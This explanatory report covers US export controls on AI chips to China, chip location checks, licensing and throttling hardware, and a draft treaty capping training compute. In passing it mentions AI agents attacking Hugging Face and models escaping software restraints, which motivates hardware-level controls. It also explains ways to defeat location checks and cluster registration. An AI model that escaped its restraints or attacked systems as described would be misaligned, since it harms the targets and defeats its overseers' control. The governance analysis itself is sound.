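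The Remote Access Security Act, which is not one of the three, would expressly let Commerce regulate chip rentals. This would resolve the legal doubt about the November rule. The AI Overwatch Act partly overlaps with it.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, who sponsor the AI Overwatch Act, want to close every route by which China gets advanced chips. Beijing accuses US lawmakers of using trade and technology as weapons. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang long opposed tighter controls, arguing that American companies need to compete in China, and Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against one of his earlier bills.

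Nvidia changed its position on 30 November, three days before Huang was due to appear before the Senate. It promised to apply the remote-access rule worldwide and asked Congress to give the rule a firm legal basis (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). One of its resellers, International Computer Concepts, supports action against smugglers but complains that honest Malaysian customers who have already passed background checks now face more paperwork. The reseller's sales chief worries about "vilifying an entire region".

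### From a missing chip to a missing system

A developer divides its chips between experiments, training and serving customers. A developer with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, so it takes longer to find the good ones. It must also train a smaller model or take longer to train one of the same size, and it can serve fewer customers at once.

The time a training run takes is roughly:

time = C / (N × s × u)

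Here *C* is the number of operations the run needs, *N* the number of chips, *s* each chip's top speed and *u* the fraction of that speed the run achieves. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and 40% is a reasonable guess for *u*. The main training of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash took an estimated 4.3 × 10^24 operations. On 750 H100s, about as many as a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence, it would take:

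4.3 × 10^24 / (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^7 seconds, or about 166 days

With 7,500 chips, training would take about 17 days. Losing nine tenths of its chips would therefore delay this developer by about five months. Training at lower precision would shorten both times, while experiments and reinforcement learning would lengthen them.

A training run ten times as large would take about four and a half years on the 750 chips, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. The limit is therefore much more likely to prevent the training of a frontier model than of one like V4.1-Flash.

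Serving a model is easier to spread across sites than training one. A company could rent a few hundred chips in each of several countries and send each customer's request to whichever site had spare capacity. BIS might decide that these sites formed a unified whole, but it would first have to discover that they were connected.

Chip controls on China also do not limit how many copies of a released open-weight model run outside China. A shortage of chips can delay DeepSeek's release and limit DeepSeek's own service, but once the weights are public, a company in any country can run them on Nvidia chips that it bought legally.

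### Shortage and adaptation

Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that they are short of good chips. Buyers obtained approval for hundreds of thousands of American chips, and others pay smugglers or rent chips abroad, which they would have little reason to do if they could easily get equivalents at home. DeepSeek's cuts to its free service and the lower output of the Huawei chips it uses also suggest a shortage.

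None of this evidence measures the effect of the controls, because popular services can run short of chips in any country and Chinese companies would want more chips even without US restrictions. Measuring the effect would require comparing DeepSeek with an otherwise identical company that could buy chips freely, and no such company exists.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which predates the November rule, accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. But it argues that DeepSeek still released a high-performing model much more cheaply than its US competitors by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data (text generated by other models). V4.1-Flash's gains over the larger V4-Pro support this argument.

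Chips still matter when training becomes more efficient. In the formula above, a more efficient method reduces *C* and export controls reduce *N*. If both fall by half, training takes as long as before, but it would have taken half as long without the controls. The controls were too weak to prevent DeepSeek's success, but that success doesn't show how much further DeepSeek would have got with more chips.

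Chinese companies may also owe some of their progress to American models. If Anthropic is right that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, greatly improves a model's abilities, then part of what looks like adaptation to scarce chips is copying. Chip controls would then have less effect while Chinese companies could collect answers from Claude.

The other main way for Chinese companies to get around the limits is to use Huawei's chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US export rules and lead to fines or prison. DeepSeek uses Ascend chips anyway. How far Huawei can replace Nvidia depends on how many chips it can make, which the controls on chipmaking machines may affect more than the controls on Nvidia's sales do.

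Of the ways Chinese companies have adapted to the limits, renting chips is the one the US government can most easily reverse. An American official can't take back a chip that a Chinese company has bought and installed in Shanghai, but if the company rents the same chip in Malaysia, the operator can end the contract and stop the work. Before November, the United States allowed rental but refused sales, which gave it possible leverage over Chinese developers. The new rule uses some of that leverage and gives developers who lose access a stronger reason to invest in Huawei's chips.

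### Military users and ordinary ones

One purpose of the controls is to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces. The public evidence is mostly about who buys the chips. C4ADS found that most of the universities and institutes that bought restricted chips had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. According to a New York Times investigation described by Lau and colleagues, Commerce approved roughly two dozen companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, and some of those companies had ties to military suppliers. Tencent and Alibaba are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

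These ties don't show what anyone ran on the chips, because a university with defence contracts also teaches students and studies medicine, and Alibaba runs online shops.

A military laboratory would not need many chips to run an openly available model. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold V4.1-Flash at 4 bits per weight, with room left for the conversations in progress. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to universities could run seven copies, if each chip has that much memory. Smuggling on this scale contributes almost nothing to training a frontier model, but it could let several laboratories run a capable one. A laboratory could also avoid smuggling by using Huawei chips.

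The controls can therefore reduce the number of systems in use and delay new ones, but they give US officials almost no control over what a system does. The November rule makes one distinction by use. It exempts data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. The same chips could also train a language model, so someone has to check that the companies are using them only for recommender systems, which requires access to the data centre's records or to the work itself.

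Chatham House proposes adding this kind of oversight to export controls. It wants governments to keep limiting computing power for training, but also to verify who uses advanced systems through the cloud and restrict "what queries can be run, at what scale and by whom". The US government could impose these rules on an American cloud company, and perhaps on a Malaysian data centre that needs a licence for its next Nvidia chips. It has no way to impose them on DeepSeek, which serves its customers from its own servers, partly on Huawei chips.

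## Chips that report their location or need a licence to run

Export rules apply mainly when someone sells, ships or rents out a chip. Once the chip is in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, US officials have to ask the owner or send an inspector to find out whether it is still there. A chip that could prove its location would make this easier. A chip could also be built to stop working unless someone keeps renewing its licence, which would give officials some control over it after export. By December 2026, Nvidia had started to require location reports from some customers, and Congress was close to making them compulsory. Chips that need a licence to run were still mostly an idea.

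### How a chip proves where it is

In a location check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it and sends the signature back. The server uses the signature to confirm which chip answered and measures how long the answer took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second and have to go both ways, so:

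greatest possible distance = speed × round-trip time / 2

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. It could be anywhere in a circle of that radius around the server. If several servers check the same chip, it must be in the area where their circles overlap.

An owner can delay a chip's answer, but that only makes the chip look further away. To look nearer, the chip would have to answer faster than a signal can travel there and back. It can't prepare the answer in advance, because the answer depends on a random number in the server's message. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur over ordinary fibre. A cautious checker would allow for microwave links and some newer kinds of fibre, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres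 a second. Even at that speed, a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out Shenzhen.

Honest owners may struggle to prove where their chips are, because indirect cable routes and network equipment add delays. A chip 600 kilometres away might take 15 milliseconds to answer, which would be consistent with it being up to 1,500 kilometres away. The checker therefore needs servers fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be.

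Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) relays the figure from a report in Tech Times. A signal in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond. Accuracy of 20 miles is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one data centre from another nearby. In September 2026 CSET also concluded that such signals were the cheapest way to check on exported chips, Infobae reports, citing MIT Technology Review. The alternatives were inspections and sworn statements by companies, which MIT Technology Review considers easier to evade.

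### What a location check can miss

Suppose an importer has told the US government that its chips will stay in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there checks on them every day.

| What has happened to the chip | What the server receives |
|---|---|
| It is working for a hospital in Kuala Lumpur | A prompt answer |
| It is in Kuala Lumpur, but a company in Hangzhou is renting it | A prompt answer |
| It is in Kuala Lumpur, but a cable has failed | No answer |
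| It is in a crate on its way to Shenzhen | No answer |
| It is running in Shenzhen without an internet connection | No answer |
| It is running in Shenzhen and is online | An answer too slow to confirm that it is in Malaysia |
| It is running in Shenzhen, and someone has copied its key to a computer in Kuala Lumpur | A prompt answer |

A chip that stops reporting can give an inspector a reason to visit, especially if 500 stop on the same day. The missing reports don't prove smuggling, because owners switch chips off for repairs and networks fail. A smuggler can hide chips' location by keeping them offline, but then can't rent them out over the internet.

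A stolen key is more serious because the check appears to succeed. The signature shows that the key is close to the server, which is evidence about the chip's location only if the key can't leave the chip. The chip's owner can work on it in a laboratory for months, and researchers have extracted secrets from many devices that were supposed to protect them.

The damage from key theft depends on how many chips it affects. If each chip has its own key and extracting one takes weeks of expert work, a smuggler might do it for a few chips but not for 10,000. If a software flaw exposes every key, hiding 10,000 chips takes little more work than hiding one. The maker might be able to fix the flaw with an update, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

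### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of tracking for American AI chips sent abroad. It dates from May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders later agreed to include a version in the final bill. Its text was still unpublished on 4 December, but people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the changes were minimal.

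Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every exported chip designed or marketed for AI data centres. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. It need not be built into the chip, because the definition includes location checks by signal, periodic audits of the buyer's premises, and regular confirmation by an American company that it still controls the chips. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and the Act doesn't direct it to require any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

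Under the June version, Commerce's final rule could also require companies to report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed away from prohibited users, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, but it would have to rely on company reports to identify the user because a location check can't do that.

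Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a company that knows the date can move chips back before inspectors arrive. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Commerce originally had 180 days to require the first mechanisms. It would now also have two years to assess whether it needs stronger ones, and up to two more to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until December 2030. Rehman claims no legal expertise and worked from the March version, but the June version sets the same limits.

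The Act says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places. Commerce could not treat this Act as an instruction to require either feature, but the clause doesn't forbid them, and a separate clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. An earlier version went further and directed Commerce to assess mechanisms that would verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

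An official who learned that a chip had reached Shenzhen would therefore have no way under the Act to stop it running. The official could trace it to the importer that lost it, refuse that importer's next licence and perhaps prosecute, but these measures would only reduce the supply of further chips.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia once claimed, about second-hand Jetson boards (small computers used in robots), that it "cannot track products after they are sold", according to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*. In March 2026 a trade association to which Nvidia belongs called the Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply. He said they never put this in writing,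 and Nvidia did not confirm it.

Other evidence suggested that tracking was feasible. Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Alphabet was already using similar tracking technology on its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says prototypes work on Nvidia's H100. It also objects to the industry's demand for proof at a global scale before any deployment, because only deployment could provide that proof.

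When Nvidia changed its position on 30 November, it also announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States must use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its records are used in BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

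The tool uses an open-source program on each server that collects data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program only reads data, so it can't control the chips. Nvidia uses this data and communication delays to judge where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

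Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the newer two generations. On Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, Nvidia has to rely more on what the server's software reports, and the server belongs to the company Nvidia is checking.

The order's effect is also hard to judge. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a starting date, listed the chips covered or explained what happens to a company that refuses. Nobody outside Nvidia has checked the figure of 100,000. If it is right, it is only about a ninth of the chips that Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers by May. The order applies only to foreign companies that rent out their Nvidia chips. Nvidia's strongest sanction would probably be to refuse further sales, which an export official can also do.

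### Licences that run out

In 2025 Foster planned a bill to track chips and keep them from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. Infobae reports that Foster will return to licensing in 2027 with a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced chips, which each chip would have to verify before going online.

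*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) summarises a design called offline licensing, in which a chip checks its licence without contacting anyone. The issuer, which might be the chipmaker or a government, writes a short message setting how much computing the chip may do and when its permission ends, then signs it with a secret key. The owner loads the signed message onto the chip, which already holds a matching public key. The chip can use this key to check the signature but not to create its own licences. The chip then counts the computing it does and stops at the limit until the owner loads another licence.

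A licence has an important advantage over an order to shut down. An AI chip sits inside a server and usually receives messages through software that the owner controls, so the owner can block the order. A licensed chip stops unless its licence is renewed, so blocking messages would only make it stop sooner. The chip does need a clock or counter that the owner can't reset, and it matters which one the licence uses. A 30-day licence expires even if the chip is in a crate, but a licence for a fixed amount of computing would still be usable after the chip was shipped to Shenzhen.

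An issuer that wants to stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence must wait until the current licence expires. With 30-day licences, a developer that needed 166 days to train a model on 750 H100s would have to renew five times, and the issuer could end the training by refusing any of these renewals. But 30 days is far too long to wait to stop a group of agents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days, so a similar attack could be over before the licence came up for renewal.

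To interrupt an attack like that, licences would have to expire within hours. But if the issuer's systems failed, honest users everywhere would also lose the use of their chips within hours. OpenAI accepted a similar risk when it designed Control Room to refuse every request if it breaks down. A Control Room failure would affect one company's research, whereas the failure of a licensing service for exported chips could affect hospitals and banks in dozens of countries.

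There is little evidence about how well licensing would work on a real AI chip. Chandra and colleagues write that prototypes now exist for this kind of enforcement, but report no tests of one. Ma and Forzani (2026) are more sceptical in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, citing a recent survey which found that the enforcement mechanisms were mostly policy proposals, not designs an engineer could build.

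### Who would renew the licence

Most discussion of licensing assumes that a government or chipmaker would decide. Chandra and colleagues propose letting the people an AI agent affects decide whether it gets more computing time. Supporters and opponents each pay into their own side, using a currency created for the purpose. If the payments on one side are *c₁* to *cₘ*, the strength of that side is:

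S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

In one example, five supporters pay 4 each, which gives them a score of (5 × √4)² = 100. A single opponent pays 36, which gives a score of (√36)² = 36. The opponent has paid more than all the supporters together, but the agent gets its licence because more people want it. If the supporters' lead later falls below a set margin, the agent does not get its next licence and stops. A separate safety limit caps the agent's computing, however popular it is.

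The formula works only if each person counts once. If the opponent split the 36 among nine false identities contributing 4 each, the opposition would rise to (9 × 2)² = 324 and easily win. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system verifies identities. They consider the main unsolved problem to be that an agent could manipulate the people voting on it. They also exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. The scheme is a mathematical model that they have not tried on actual chips or voters.

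### Programmable guarantees

A licence of this kind controls whether a chip may run and for how long. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), proposed by Petrie and others in 2025, would add rules about what it may run. Chandra and colleagues describe flexHEG as a programmable layer on the AI chip that could enforce a hard limit on capability. For example, the layer might stop a job after a set number of operations, or prevent the chip from joining with more than a set number of others. Because the layer is programmable, the rules could change without replacing the chip.

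That flexibility would be useful, since a limit chosen in 2026 might be badly out of date by 2030. But the owner would need to know who can change the rules, because anyone who can send a new limit can also set it to zero. Chandra and colleagues treat flexHEG as one way to enforce their licences and give no measurements of its speed, cost or resistance to tampering.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

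Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton proposed a milder form of control in July 2026. They want to be able to slow AI work on a chip with little effect on other work. They are mainly concerned about a model escaping its restrictions, rather than about smuggling. An AI agent with broad access to a computer might be able to change the software meant to restrain it, so they put the control in circuits that no software on the machine can reach.

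The method relies on AI chips spending much of their time moving data. A chip keeps data it will soon need in a small, fast memory called a cache, because fetching it from the main memory takes longer. The design can shrink the cache, delay its responses or limit how much data it sends at once. It can also restrict access to another fast memory that the processors in each group share.

These changes affect the two stages of inference differently. When a model reads a prompt, it handles many tokens together and reuses a lot of data, so cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80%. That cut had almost no effect on writing the answer. The model writes one token at a time and often has to wait for data, so making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance on writing by 80%, with almost no effect on reading.

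A chip that loses 80% of its performance takes five times as long to do the same work. A server that had been producing 20,000 tokens a second for 400 agents could then support only 80 at the same speed per agent. The circuits that slow the chip would need at most roughly 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond on an Nvidia A100.

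Nobody has built this into a chip. All the results come from a simulation of the A100, a chip from 2020, running calculations typical of models such as DeepSeek-V3, and real chips might behave differently. An operator with five times as many chips could also make up for the lost speed.

The design also leaves open who decides when to slow a chip. Ma and Forzani suggest a signed order from a trusted authority, or a detector on the chip itself. Slowing is most useful when somebody is suspicious but not yet sure. In September, OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to end a run after a reviewer saw the alert. If the run had been slowed to a fifth of its speed, the agent could have done roughly what it normally does in half an hour.

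### What a chip can know about its work

Suppose two customers each rent eight chips in Kuala Lumpur to run V4.1-Flash, and both ask it to look for weaknesses in a hospital's software. One works for the hospital and will fix what the model finds, while the other plans to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom.

The chips are genuine, in the right place and validly licensed. The two jobs involve similar calculations in a similar pattern, so the Princeton design would slow both equally. A further technique, workload attestation, could prove which model ran and how much computing it used, but the results would be the same for both jobs. Even the customers' requests might match word for word. The jobs differ in the first customer's contract with the hospital and in what each customer does with the answer, neither of which is recorded on the chip.

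Chips could enforce somewhat finer rules if they checked the weights. A chip could block any model on a list of dangerous ones, but users could get around the list by converting or retraining the weights. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, but a researcher who altered a model, even slightly, would need approval to run it.

A chip could go further and run a classifier on the requests and answers. Ma and Forzani mention a detector of this kind, but say it depends on progress in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Running the classifier would still be direct oversight, carried out on the chip. The classifier could not confirm what the customer intended, just as OpenAI's classifiers could not confirm that an officer had checked a list of targets. Businesses would also object to a chip that inspected their confidential data on behalf of a foreign government.

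Chandra and colleagues address this limit by splitting verification into two parts. Hardware provides facts, such as which model ran, and a separate process assesses whether the agent caused harm. People can challenge the findings of that process.

Chips are better at measuring how much computation is done than what it is for. To stop every training run above a certain size, whoever is behind it, a controller needs only to count operations and find out which chips are working together. This is why proposals for a treaty on large chip clusters discuss such mechanisms. The count is of very little help to a controller that wants to stop ransom attacks but allow security tests.

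### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia has opposed any built-in means of disabling its chips. It said in August 2025 that its chips do not and should not have kill switches, because a switch would create a single point of failure for hackers to exploit. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with this position because it can't turn anything off. Nvidia also has a commercial reason for its position, since few customers would want a chip that a foreign government could disable.

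China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to question it about such features in the H20. A reader's comment under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the Chinese side as claiming that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Another reader asked how a chip inside a computer, with no network connection of its own, could receive the command. Beijing published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied the claim.

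Even if the suspicion is wrong, a Chinese company that fears an American off switch has another reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips the US government can neither count nor license. European customers might reason similarly after the Fable 5 order. An off switch in the chip could also stop open-weight models on a customer's own servers, which that order did not do.

Someone else could also gain control of the switch, and the harm would depend on its design. A thief who steals the key that signs licences can use it to keep smuggled chips running, which defeats the control but doesn't shut down legitimate users' chips. Stealing the key to an off-switch may let the thief stop every chip that has one. To shut down licensed chips, an attacker would have to prevent the issuer from renewing the licences until they ran out. That is much easier with hourly licences than with 30-day ones, but hourly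 licences also stop a dangerous system sooner.

The Princeton proposal would do less damage if misused, because a slowed chip still works and programs that need little data would run almost as fast. But for the same reason, it would do little about a chip that has reached a military laboratory. Supporters of a stronger control can fairly reply that location reports would do even less about such a chip. The laboratory can keep it offline, and the Chip Security Act provides no way to stop the chip from working.

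Sharing control would reduce the risk that one government abuses it. If five governments held keys and a licence needed signatures from any three, no single government could shut off the others' chips or license its own in secret. Any three could still cut off the other two, and all five would have to trust that the chips checked the signatures.

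## A proposed treaty to monitor large chip clusters

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that warns that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement to stop everyone from training more powerful models, whatever their purpose. It would do this by counting chips and computing operations.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades, until people know how to build such a system safely, but everyone could keep using existing AI. They concede that the political will does not yet exist. An earlier draft treaty, *An international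 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

### What the agreement would forbid

The 2025 draft limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations in the training run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
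|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Banned |
| More than 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

The limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Under this agreement, DeepSeek could not have trained V4.1-Flash, which took an estimated 4.3 × 10^24 operations.

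To get approval, a developer must show its code and training data to the agreement's technical agency and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China must be at the site, and either country's inspectors can refuse approval. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. It can also make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

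The treaty would require governments to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Companies would still own their chips, but some would have to move small clusters into a monitored data centre and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction.

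### Why the line is at sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues chose a cluster size that would make a banned training run too slow to be practical. At 16-bit precision and 40% of full speed, 16 chips together do:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

At that rate, 10^22 operations take about 18 days and 10^24 take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit precision, which doubles the chips' speed, and 50% use. By either estimate, the owner of an unregistered cluster could evade the approval rule within weeks, but would need years to train a banned new model. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of unapproved training because models trained with about 10^22 operations have so far seemed harmless.

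The limit on further training is easier to break. The same 16 chips could perform 10^23 operations in about six months, or 73 days on the more cautious assumptions. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each and published the weights of many of them. So someone could take a powerful model and illegally retrain it in months without owning enough chips to register. Removing a model's safeguards takes only minutes of training, far below every limit in the draft.

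### What sixteen chips can already run

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, easily enough to run a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, or even DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Training needs much more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte for running a model at 4 bits, because it also stores the information needed to adjust the weights. Sixteen H100s can therefore train a model with only about 80 billion weights by this method, though they can run one with two trillion.

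The cluster could also run many agents without its owner having to register anything. If each of its two eight-chip servers could run 400 agents, the cluster could run 800 at once, about two-thirds as many as used the message board during OpenAI's breach.

Scher and colleagues knew their draft treaty would leave existing models in use. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public, and want governments to act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run. In August 2025, it was not obvious to them that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. If a model could, they say, governments would have to control inference too, using more invasive measures.

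OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than a year later. The attack doesn't refute the draft treaty, which was not designed to prevent ordinary hacking. But an agreement can't withdraw capable open-weight models that developers release before it takes effect.

People may also get more from old models by using more computation for each answer. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or try repeatedly. If those figures were right, a model trained just within the agreement's limit could gain an ability that the limit was supposed to prevent.

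### What inspectors could verify

Counting chips is the easiest task, because inspectors can walk through a data centre and compare serial numbers with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of staff. Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site continuously at first, and note that the US nuclear regulator already keeps two inspectors at each commercial power plant.

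A power meter shows whether the chips are busy. Ten thousand H100s at 700 watts each draw 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. But a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies one as the other.

Network traffic gives a better clue to whether chips are training a model or running one. In ordinary training, many chips must constantly combine their changes to the weights, which takes far more communication than inference. Inspectors could therefore require a data centre to use slow cables between its machines, so that it could serve customers but not train efficiently. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time producing attempts, which looks like inference.

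Software can combine several of these signals. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from an MIT supercomputer used power draw, network traffic, memory traffic and processor load to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers on operators who deliberately disguised their work, which a treaty inspector would have to expect.

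Even if a classifier is 95% accurate, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are secret training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It would flag 9 or 10 of the secret runs and about 50 innocent jobs. Inspectors would have to investigate all of these roughly 60 jobs, perhaps by looking at the code, to find the secret runs.

The draft also lets inspectors check whether a data centre ran the model it declared. The operator would log its work, and inspectors would repeat a sample on chips they trusted, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. If the operator had falsified a share *f* of the entries and inspectors repeated *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry would be:

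1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of log entries are false and inspectors repeat the work in 300 entries, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, assuming that a repeat always exposes one. Repeating logged work can't reveal secret work that the operator leaves out of the log, so inspectors would also have to compare the logged work with how long the chips were busy. If the chips ran for 20 hours and the logged work takes only 15, inspectors would need an explanation for the other five.

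Repeating the work requires access to the model and to customers' requests. Cryptography might remove that need. A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing the weights or the request, that a particular model produced an answer, but Ansari found no major provider offering one and judges that the method needs years of research. A protected area on the chip could instead provide evidence of what ran. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that existing versions of these areas did not support work spread over several chips, which large models require.

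During an approved training run, a developer could save copies of the weights at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector could then rerun a few of those intervals and check whether each one produces the next saved copy. Ansari considers this method promising but unfinished, since nobody has yet shown that it is both secure and efficient.

If inspectors can't confirm what a chip is doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch it off. The treaty also allows remote monitoring and shutdown through the chips themselves, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop a version that works against a government that secretly cheats.

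### Where hardware can replace oversight of use

Ansari lists 20 ways to govern a model in use. For nine of them, a hardware version from Ansari's separate list of 20 can do a similar job. Three more depend on evidence from the hardware.

| Task | Through the hardware | On the model in use | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Check who is renting chips | Check who holds the account | Similar job |
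| Limit the amount of work | Slow the chips | Limit each customer's requests | Similar job |
| Stop the work | Switch off the chips | Suspend the deployment | Similar job |
| Keep work in permitted countries | Verify where the chips are | Restrict which regions may run the model | The regional rule depends on the chips' location |
| Show how an answer was produced | Have the chip keep verifiable records | Attach a certificate to the answer | The certificate depends on the chip's records |
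| Block a dangerous answer | None | Filter the output | No hardware version |

Some of these pairs are only loosely similar. For example, switching off a chip cuts off every customer using it, while suspending one deployment can leave the others running.

Ansari also sets two conditions for replacing one version with the other. The activity must happen mainly at the stage the regulator controls, and developers must not be able to make up for less training with more inference. The draft agreement meets these conditions if the danger comes only from much larger models that nobody has trained yet, but not if someone can do serious harm by running an existing model for longer, because the limits on training don't apply to inference.

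When the conditions fail, Ansari expects controls that combine hardware evidence with oversight of the model to become more important. Governments could support some of these controls through an international agreement, for example by agreeing on who verifies attestations and by monitoring inference that crosses borders. But Ansari considers permissions for individual agents' actions irrelevant to a treaty, because providers and customers set them separately for each deployment.

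Built-in meters for counting a chip's operations would help treaty inspectors most, but they are also the least ready hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become common enough. If chipmakers had started in December 2026, the meters would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that the hardware need only reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, not make it impossible. That makes the engineering easier, but someone would still have to respond to any tampering.

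### Training spread over the internet

A developer could try to avoid registration by splitting a training run among many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each have 1,600 chips, which at 40% of full speed would perform 10^24 operations in about 18 days. If slow connections cut that speed to a quarter, the run would still take about 72 days. The draft treats sites that work together as one cluster, so the run would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were connected.

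Ordinary training would be very slow over the internet because the chips communicate so often. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. For a model with 10 billion weights at 16 bits each, a full set of changes is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 1 gigabit a second. If the sites do this once an hour, they spend only about 4% of their time sending, so an inspector would not find the constant heavy traffic of an ordinary training cluster.

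Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way, on machines on different continents and at ordinary internet speeds. If one of these models trained on a trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives:

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 operations

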